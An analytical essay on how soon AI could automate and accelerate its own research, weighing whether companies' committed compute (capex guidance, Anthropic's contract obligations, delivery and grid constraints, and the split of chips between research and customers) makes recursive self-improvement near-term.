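# How Soon AI Could Accelerate Its Own Research, and Whether Committed Compute Makes That Near-Term

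## What recursive self-improvement means and how committed compute enters the argument

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which in turn do more of it. It is full when the research needs no human work, and partial when humans still do some of it. Leading AI companies pursue it openly. OpenAI, for example, aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). As a share of US GDP, the leading companies are investing more than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Given these goals and this investment, some people expect self-improvement within a year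 or two, partly because the computing power it would need is already on order.

The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea of recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

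### Four things that share a name

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" in a purely structural sense, to mean that AI contributes to making AI. The word is a little misleading, because no program has to rewrite its own code. A model that helps build a quite different successor also counts.

People disagree more seriously about how much feedback the term requires. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that some people mean any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a loop that runs without people. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses one of the strictest definitions, a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. *The Dynamics of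 Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses a broader one that includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether self-improvement has begun.

It helps to keep four situations apart.

AI can assist researchers by drafting code, finding bugs or suggesting hypotheses, while a person decides what to do with the results. Toner and colleagues report that some observers find this no more remarkable than the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

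AI can do most of the research tasks, while people choose the questions and judge the answers. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a milestone called the Automated Coder, which means the full automation of coding. A company could reach it and still depend on its researchers for everything else. The leading companies have already moved some way beyond using AI for assistance. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, their staff now delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all their coding.

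*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable test for when AI could replace human researchers: it must be able to make improvements on its own that are at least equivalent to theirs, at an equal cost. The cost condition matters because a system that matches a good researcher but needs a thousand times the budget would not replace anyone. Even if AI passes the test, researchers might keep their jobs because of regulation or slow adoption.

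Finally, the loop can keep accelerating. This claim about pace does not follow from any of the other three. Cunningham and colleagues speak of self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster without growth in human staff, the stock of chips, or anything else outside the loop. Suppose that a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring a further 5%, which brings another 2.5%, and so on. The gains level off at a total of roughly 20%. If each gain brought a larger one, they would compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this difference as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The loop amplifies improvements when the number is above 1 and damps them when it is below 1. An outsider may not be able to tell whether the number is above 1, because progress can be rapid even when it is lower, for instance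 if companies keep buying chips, and the number can pass 1 before any acceleration shows.

Good concluded that a machine able to do the research would set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that the explosion may not come, either because new ideas get harder to find or because some input other than intelligence runs short. Acceleration can also begin before AI replaces the researchers. In their model, it depends on how strongly better AI raises research output, and people can remain part of that research throughout.

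Writers call the acceleration a software intelligence explosion when software improvements alone drive it, with no growth in computing power. Chan, Winter and colleagues concentrate on this case because a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while getting better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and construction.

### What researchers do, and what they need chips for

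AI research is largely experimental. Suppose a team suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Someone has to choose this question over dozens of others, write the code, and assemble the data. The team trains several small models on the old mix and the new one, watches the runs for crashes, and works out whether the difference in scores is real. If it is, the team repeats the test with larger models, because a change that helps a small model may do little for a big one. Changes that still help go into a full-scale training run, which can take three months or more.

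*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Most leading companies split this work between research scientists and research engineers. The scientists mainly choose hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get computing time. The engineers mainly write code, keep experiments running and look for efficiencies. Toner and colleagues found that AI has so far been most useful for the engineers' work, though the two jobs overlap a good deal. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball describes most of the work as a grind for small gains, and the pursuit of entirely new approaches as much rarer. If Ball is right, AI could take over much of the work before it can come up with original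 ideas.

Computing power, or compute, enters the cycle in three ways:

- Training compute is the computation that produces a model meant for deployment.
- Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, as the team did with its small models.
- Inference compute runs models after training, whether they answer customers or work as automated researchers.

Many of the same chips can do all three jobs, so an hour spent on one is an hour lost to the others.

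In automated research, inference compute supplies the labour that salaries would otherwise pay for. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimated how much labour OpenAI's inference compute could supply. OpenAI has enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. They assume that expert-level systems would need about as much compute to run as today's. The estimate also includes all of OpenAI's inference capacity, even whatever now serves paying customers. The automated researchers would also need chips to run their experiments.

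### Measuring progress and speed-up

AI progress comes from more and better chips and from software progress, which means gains from better algorithms, data and methods. Researchers usually express software progress as the extra compute that would have given the same improvement. For example, by the measure Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The estimates they collect for recent years vary widely and include a threefold gain per year for pretraining, the first and most general phase of training, and a tenfold gain per year for the whole training process.

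Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through software progress. In a simple example from METR (2025), a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given result, so effective compute has grown fourfold. However, some algorithms help only in very large models, so part of what looks like software progress may depend on the growth of compute.

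Labour uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the work a researcher gets done in a given time. The progress multiplier is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up AI progress as a whole, and it is normally smaller than labour uplift.

Take a company whose effective compute normally doubles four times a year, twice through additional chips and twice through better software. Its researchers spend half their time on code. AI tools now let them produce four times as much code, and change nothing else about their work. In an analysis of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) starts from a standard economic formula:

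research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time spent on coding. If β is one half, four times the code doubles the output, because the square root of 4 is 2, so the labour uplift is 2. But experiments still have to wait for chips, so suppose software progress is only 1.5 times as fast as before. The company then gets three doublings a year from software instead of two. It still gets two from chips, because AI assistance has not changed how many it buys. The total rises from four doublings a year to five, a progress multiplier of 1.25.

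So a fourfold rise in code produces 25% faster progress. Counting software progress alone would give a multiplier of 1.5 for the same company, and a survey of its staff might well give 2. Claims about how much AI "speeds up research" are hard to compare unless it is clear which of these quantities each one describes.

### The committed-compute argument

Committed compute is capacity that companies have ordered, contracted, financed or begun to build but do not yet use. In February 2026, Ball made a version of the argument from committed compute. Ball wrote that within the year every leading AI company would start running data centres far larger than any before, just as automated researchers came into serious use. Ball thought the new capacity alone might unlock a backlog of capabilities.

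Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The capacity is committed: the orders, contracts and financing are firm enough to count on.
2. It will arrive on time, which for a claim about the near term means within a year or two.
3. Enough of it will go to AI research, after customers and other uses have taken their share.
4. AI systems that run on it can do the research.
5. The resulting speed-up will sustain itself, or will at least be large.

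The argument can fail at any of these steps. A lender can withdraw, or a finished building can wait for a grid connection. Customers may pay so much for inference that little compute is left for experiments. AI systems may write excellent code but choose poor research questions. Chan, Winter and colleagues list several frictions that could hold back the acceleration even if AI systems do all the research: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as long training runs.

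The five premises affect one another, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. If they were independent and each 80% likely, all five would hold about one time in three. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, so if premise 4 holds, further commitments become easier to finance and honour. But serving the customers who provide that revenue uses chips that researchers also need, which makes premise 3 harder to satisfy.

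The argument also has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, committed compute is enough to bring about self-improvement once the chips are running. This is true only if larger training runs and more experiments can themselves produce the ability to do research. Anthropic comes close to this view in places. It describes large-scale research progress as "mostly a function of tools and resources", and expects that once AI systems build their own successors, the supply of compute and the discovery of efficiencies will set the pace. But that describes what happens after AI has replaced the researchers. Anthropic is more cautious about whether AI will replace them. It accepts that more compute and data may not produce the judgement of a great researcher, although it thinks progress is unlikely to stall.

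The weak form of the argument is only that committed compute removes one obstacle. If AI systems become able to do the research in the next few years, a lack of chips will not stop them. Ball's version is closer to this form. Ball asks readers to grant that substantial automation is near, based on what the models can already do, and then brings in the new data centres. The weak form is much easier to defend, but it cannot establish when AI systems will be able to do the research, which requires evidence about the systems themselves.

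Researchers disagree about how big an obstacle the new chips remove. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), treat AI research as produced from two inputs, cognitive labour and research compute. If labour can substitute for compute, automated researchers could make a lot of progress on existing chips, and the chips on order matter less. If it cannot, the automated researchers soon run out of compute for experiments, the self-improvement loop stalls, and each new data centre matters a great deal. In that second case, the speed-up depends on chip deliveries. It could be very large while the new capacity arrives, but it would not be self-sustaining as Cunningham and colleagues define the term, because their definition allows no growth in compute.

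## How much computing power has been committed and how firm the commitments are

The argument from committed compute depends on the commitments being firm enough to count on and the machines arriving within a year or two. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta expect capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, mostly chips, data centres and power equipment) of $720–740 billion in 2026. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Some of this money has already bought working chips, but some depends on unfinished data centres or on contracts that either side can end in three months.

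### What it costs to withdraw

Roughly from firmest to loosest, there are seven kinds of commitment:

1. Chips already installed. The owner has paid, so giving up saves only the running costs and whatever the hardware fetches second-hand.
2. Chips on order. The terms are usually private. A buyer that cancels may lose its deposit or owe the chipmaker for work already under way, though while chips are scarce another customer would probably take its place.
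3. Take-or-pay cloud contracts. The customer owes a minimum payment even if it uses nothing, so withdrawing saves very little. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, describes two contracts of this kind. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference.
4. Leases. A tenant that stops paying defaults, and the lenders can recover their money from the chips or the building. Anthropic's chip leases run for about five years and some of its power deals for twenty, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Rent often starts only on delivery, so a tenant may owe nothing for a building that never opens.
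5. Spending guidance, meaning the forecast a company gives its investors. Cutting it breaks no contract. By the end of September, however, the four companies had already spent over $515 billion of the year's total, so little of the 2026 guidance is still open to change.
6. Options and conditional contracts. Anthropic rents chips from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and from early 2027 either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, so leaving would cost Anthropic about $9 billion in notice.
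7. Announced plans. Dropping one costs only some embarrassment. The chip designer Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, for instance, describe a platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts of AI hardware through 2028. (The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw.) Their first deal covers a little over one gigawatt.

The SpaceX deal ranks near the bottom of this list because the contract is loose, but the chips it covers are already running in SpaceX's data centres. If Anthropic left, SpaceX could use them itself or find another tenant. The contract therefore greatly affects how much compute Anthropic will have next year but has little effect on the world's total.

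### What the four largest buyers are spending

| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | over $45bn | over $140bn (an estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | over $210bn | over $640bn | $720–740bn |

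The figures come from Fitzgerald, except Microsoft's quarterly figure, which is the total minus the other three. The quarter's spending was 84% higher than a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have told investors to expect more spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

Only part of this spending buys AI chips. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending. At Alphabet, about 65% of spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and the other 35% to data centres. The split affects how soon the spending adds computing power, because a server can be used soon after it arrives, while a data centre takes years to build.

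Capital expenditure measures money already spent, so the obligations that companies disclose to investors are a better guide to future spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, which cover infrastructure, inventory and energy among other things, and a further $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not yet begun. Sean reports that Amazon had $165 billion of leases that had not started. Meta owns a fifth of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2029 and 2028 respectively. Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies is late.

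Adding these totals to those of the AI companies would count some hardware twice. When Anthropic commits to pay Google for chips and Google then orders those chips, both sums cover the same hardware. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon alone make up about 19% of the $578 billion of business that Amazon's cloud division has under contract.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have signed

Anthropic's compute obligations became public on 26 October, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares on the stock market. It has amended the filing several times since. The total was hard to work out from the first version. That day, Forlini (2026) put it at up to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, while Kahn (2026) included chip leases and reached $750 billion in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear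 it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A week later Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion, which it raised to $900.9 billion on 10 November.

Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion of that, or 8%, in the twelve months after September 2026, and this is the part that matters for a claim about the next year or two. The company expects to incur about half of the total by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

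The main contracts differ a good deal in how easily Anthropic could leave them:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | It must make up any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon | at least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or block by block where Microsoft has not delivered |
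| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | May 2026 to 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Sean sets out the terms for the first three, and Forlini gives the amount for SpaceX. Anthropic has also begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the site, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases dedicated chips. The rent is $125.2 billion over five years.

According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is soft, meaning that either someone can terminate the contract or the supplier must first secure financing, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's deal with the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. But only $4.3 billion of the soft portion was due within a year, so nearly everything Anthropic expects to pay by September 2027 is firm.

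Anthropic can also afford the first year. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost twice what it owed over the following twelve months.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, which the company described as significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year contracts. This spending helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. A company with enough money can therefore expand faster than its long-term contracts allow, but it does so largely by outbidding other users for existing chips, which doesn't increase the world's total.

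In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. This figure is older than Anthropic's, and the two can't really be compared because Altman's does not separate binding contracts from early-stage partnerships. The 20-gigawatt financing platform is also meant to serve OpenAI, among other companies, but it is still mostly a plan.

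### From dollars to chips to computation

Dollar totals don't measure how much research a company could do with the hardware. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, documents one of Anthropic's contracts in enough detail to trace it most of the way from dollars to research capacity.

The contract is for Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created for this one deal. The company uses the money to buy racks of TPUs that together draw more than one gigawatt, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The company repays the lenders with Anthropic's rent.

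The number of chips a gigawatt can power depends on the TPU model, so this calculation assumes the racks hold Ironwood, which Google introduced in April 2025. Google said then that a cluster of 9,216 Ironwood chips draws nearly 10 megawatts, or about 1.09 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the supporting equipment. Each chip can perform up to about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real workloads run below this peak rate, so the calculation also assumes that the chips achieve 40% of it.

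| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars to power | $34.5bn for slightly over 1 GW | about $34bn per gigawatt |
| Power to chips | 1 GW ÷ 1.09 kW | about 920,000 chips |
| Chips to peak speed | 920,000 × 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 × 10²¹ operations a second |
| Peak to realistic speed | × 0.4 | 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second |
| Speed to yearly output | × 31.5 million seconds | about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations a year |

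OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, according to the usual outside estimates. The hardware from this contract could repeat that training run about 1,300 times in one year. That count could easily be off by a factor of two, because a newer TPU would do more work per watt and a badly run cluster would do less.

Epoch AI expects the lenders to release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, roughly as the chips arrive. An average stage would pay for about $2.2 billion of equipment, or about 58,000 chips. Installation of the first racks had already begun when Epoch AI published its study in August 2026. By summer 2027 the lenders should have paid out about $24 billion, enough for roughly 640,000 chips, with the rest to follow soon after.

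Developers have borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Anthropic's TPUs. The sites range from 168 to 430 megawatts and total 1.43 gigawatts. The borrowing comes to $10.6 billion per gigawatt, less than a third of the cost of the chips. Delays in building or powering the sites can still leave the chips idle.

A smaller contract helps check the price. Forkast reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay $10 billion over six years for 133 megawatts of Nvidia hardware in Norway. That is $75 billion per gigawatt over the full term, compared with roughly $45 billion per gigawatt to buy the TPUs and construct the buildings. The difference seems reasonable, because a rental price normally also covers interest, operation and the owner's profit. At the Norwegian rate of $12.5 billion per gigawatt per year, the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes in its next twelve months would rent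 between five and six gigawatts. The actual capacity is probably lower, because some of the money goes on expensive short-term capacity.

Broadcom will supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, on top of one gigawatt arriving in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. The supply agreement runs through 2031. At the same ratios, the full 3.5 gigawatts would add roughly 9 × 10²⁸ operations a year, but 2027 is only when deliveries start, so the full capacity may arrive later.

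### What delays delivery

Recent contracts give a fair idea of how long new capacity takes to arrive after a deal is signed. Microsoft signed its deal with Anthropic in November 2025, and the term started a year later. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the developer TeraWulf recorded a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky in July 2026, with delivery spread across 2027 and 2028. Meta's projects in Texas and Louisiana are two and three years away. If these lead times are typical, most of the new capacity that will be running by the end of 2027 is already under contract, and much of what companies sign from now on will arrive too late to support a claim about the next year or two.

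Four things in particular slow delivery. The *World Energy Outlook*, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) published on 19 November 2026, lists all of them, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026):

- Chip packaging is the step in which a factory joins the processor and its memory into one unit. Few factories can do it at the required precision, so finished processors may have to wait.
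- AI chips need a special type of fast, stacked memory, which only a handful of companies make.
- A data centre needs transformers, switchgear and often its own generators, and their manufacturers can't expand as fast as demand has.
- The local network must have spare capacity before it can connect a large new site, and adding capacity may mean building new power lines.

The IEA considers the grid a particularly serious problem. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the IEA expects that developers will never build some of them. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the IEA also counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts.

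The IEA's electricity projection also gives a rough limit on the total. The agency expects the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*), up from about 485 in 2025 (Enlit World, April 2026). That is a rise in average demand from 55 gigawatts to 114. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, or some 9 gigawatts a year. Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and with Google and Broadcom together cover up to 10 gigawatts, by the company's own account on the website of its investor GIC. One company's contracts would thus take up about a year of the projected worldwide growth in AI facilities' power demand. The comparison is a little unfair, because data centres draw less on average than their rated capacity, and the IEA's scenario includes only policies governments have already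 announced. Still, either the IEA's projection is too low or the AI companies will not all get what they have signed for by 2030.

A lack of financing could also delay deliveries, though the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to hold back the leading companies in the near term. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on the TPU loan if Anthropic stopped paying, but lenders still provided $4.5 billion without that protection, charging 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%.

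In October Musk claimed that lenders had almost entirely cut off companies whose revenue depends on AI data centres. His company SpaceX competes with them in renting out computing power, so his claim should be discounted somewhat. But Anthropic has since added a similar warning to its prospectus, saying that some of its suppliers rely on outside financing and that if they can't get it, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Musk's claim and Epoch AI's account may both be right, because Epoch AI studied deals backed by Google or Broadcom, and a small cloud company without such a backer would find it much harder to borrow.

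In January 2026, Epoch AI's separate series on the world's AI chips showed total computing capacity growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling roughly every seven months. If a company planned to grow at that rate but all its deliveries slipped by six months, it would have only about 55% of the compute it had planned for any given date. It would reach each planned level six months late, provided the delays didn't get longer.

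Both premises hold up fairly well for the next year or so, although some capacity will be months late. The contracts are firm, lenders have committed the money, and the first racks are running. The case weakens from late 2027, when conditional contracts and crowded power grids start to matter more.

### Spending as a bet on self-improvement

In August 2026 Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, told a summit at the University of California, Berkeley, that recursive self-improvement is a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the spending on AI, The Information reported. Sekhon also said that AI revenues "don't sustain the capital expenditures we're making so far", according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*, and warned of a possible "air pocket" in which companies spend the money but the revenue never comes.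 Sekhon still thought it unwise to bet against self-improvement, because the beginnings of it already exist.

The largest buyers' accounts support the point about revenue. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was $62 billion in the year to September, down from $209 billion the year before. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

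Sekhon's remark creates a problem for anyone who treats the spending as a sign that self-improvement is near. If companies buy chips because they expect self-improvement, the purchases are evidence of that expectation, and citing them as a reason to share it is circular.

How much the spending should persuade anyone depends on how likely it would have been anyway. Suppose someone starts out thinking it 20% likely that self-improvement is near. Suppose also that companies would spend this much with a probability of 90% if it were near, and 70% if it were not, since they would still have customers to serve and rivals to keep up with. By Bayes' rule, the observer should then move from 20% to about 24%:

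(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.24

The numbers are made up, but the shift is small whenever the two probabilities are close. It is even smaller for someone who has already accounted for the companies' public forecasts, because the spending provides mostly the same information.

One objection is that executives know more than outsiders because they see unreleased models, and that they risk real money on their judgement. This has some force. Rijo reports that Anthropic now warns investors it "may imminently meet", on its internal estimates, its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A company faces legal penalties for misleading investors, so the warning deserves some weight, although prospectuses also tend to list every conceivable risk. But the persuasive evidence here would be the internal estimates, which an outsider could weigh without looking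 at the chip orders.

Some of the spending is meant to serve customers rather than to pursue self-improvement. Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and it spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, justifies the company's spending by customer demand, and Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Alphabet's results. Customer demand makes a collapse in spending less likely, but it doesn't make the spending stronger evidence that self-improvement is near, since companies would buy chips to serve paying customers even if automated research were decades away.

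The best reply to the circularity objection is that the committed-compute argument depends on the hardware existing, not on the buyers' opinions. A TPU runs experiments equally well whether the forecast behind its purchase was sound or foolish. Even a default would leave the machines intact. If Anthropic stopped paying for its leased TPUs, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. A crash might make compute cheaper for whoever still wanted to do research.

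This reply works for the weak form of the argument, in which the chips only remove an obstacle. It is much stronger for installed chips than for planned ones, because executives or lenders who lost faith in self-improvement could stop buying or funding the planned ones as soon as their contracts allowed. Their motive therefore matters more for chips planned further ahead. Cunningham and colleagues list capital, power and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on future compute.

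Anthropic's position shows how such a reversal could spread. By June 2026 its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future payments, and many can leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are its suppliers, investors, customers and competitors. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, Anthropic would have less money to pay them, their stakes in Anthropic would lose value, and lenders would see both happen at the same time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its expectations, so that it could still pay its bills. A loss of confidence in 2027 would have little effect on the chips arriving that year. The spending most at risk would be the conditional $213.8 billion, nearly all of which Anthropic expects to pay after September 2027, and the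 spending that other companies have so far only forecast.

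## How much of the new compute can go to AI research

Many of the chips that contracts bring to data centres will be used for something other than AI research. About half of Google's machine-learning compute served its cloud customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and Meta probably used about half of its AI chips to recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI measures chips in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. At the end of 2025, five of the largest AI developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Nvidia and Google had by then produced the equivalent of about 17 million, though some of those chips were not running yet.

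Developers can raise their share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's total has grown. A company can't outgrow the total indefinitely, because it takes a larger share each year. Epoch AI argues that the whole build-out would have to accelerate for developers to keep scaling, and spending is already close to $1 trillion a year.

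### Four uses for the same chips

A laboratory divides its chips among final training runs, experiments, customers and, increasingly, AI systems that do research. A final training run occupies thousands of connected chips for weeks or months. Customers expect an answer within seconds and may switch to a rival if they don't get one. Experiments and AI research systems can usually wait, so they are the easiest to cut when chips run short.

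These uses overlap. In reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, much of the computation goes to running the model. Laboratories also run finished models to write training data for new ones. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, on hardware that Anthropic may be unable to redirect to research. Epoch AI estimates that this hardware made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

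Customers are hard to turn away because their money pays for the chips. Williams (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its compute commitments. If half of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026 went to serving customers, each of those dollars brought in about $3.40. Moving $1 billion of chips from customers to research would cost more than $3 billion in sales if customers were waiting for those chips.

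Chips seem to have been scarce that quarter. The $5.0 billion of short-term compute that Rijo reports was about half of the quarter's computing bill, and Anthropic is unlikely to have paid a premium for it if it had chips to spare. Falling prices worsen the shortage, because a company must then serve more tokens to earn the same revenue. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

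Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a business plan built around "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, with a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this has a strong incentive to give up some sales now to free compute for research.

Weak demand could help research for a while. Williams suggests that demand for Anthropic's products may be nearing saturation. If sales stalled, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon would still cover chips that its researchers could use. This would last only while the company could keep paying, and it would probably contract for less capacity afterwards.

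### What laboratories have spent on research

In 2024, most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments and other preparatory work. Epoch AI inferred from press reports that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for serving customers. It estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost only about $500 million, based on their likely size, duration and hardware. The other $4.5 billion, about two thirds of OpenAI's total compute spending, went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. These numbers are rough because the press reports drew on investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the end of the year, and because Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over time.

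Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that went public in January 2026. The share at OpenAI was 9.6%. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is somewhat smaller than their share of spending.

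More recent estimates show customers taking a larger part:

| Company and year | Research and development | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8bn | about $8bn | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | about 60% |

All three rows are based on Epoch AI's work. For Anthropic, it used press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year and calculated the cost of serving customers from a reported gross margin of 40%.

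OpenAI's research share fell by a third in a year, but if its chips are divided in the same proportions as its spending, its research compute still grew about threefold, from under 300,000 H100s to around 900,000. Research compute can grow even as the final training run shrinks. OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it probably used more to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments.

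OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half went to research, research would get $25 billion. Research would get less than the $8 billion it received in 2025 only if its share were below 16%.

Anthropic's 2026 compute split between research and serving customers is harder to estimate. In the first half of the year it had $16.3 billion of revenue and $8.9 billion of compute and infrastructure expense, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If serving customers had still cost 60% of revenue, as in 2025, it would have cost $9.8 billion, more than the entire compute bill, so that share must have fallen. Research got about 27% of the compute if serving cost 40% of revenue, and about 64% if it cost 20%.

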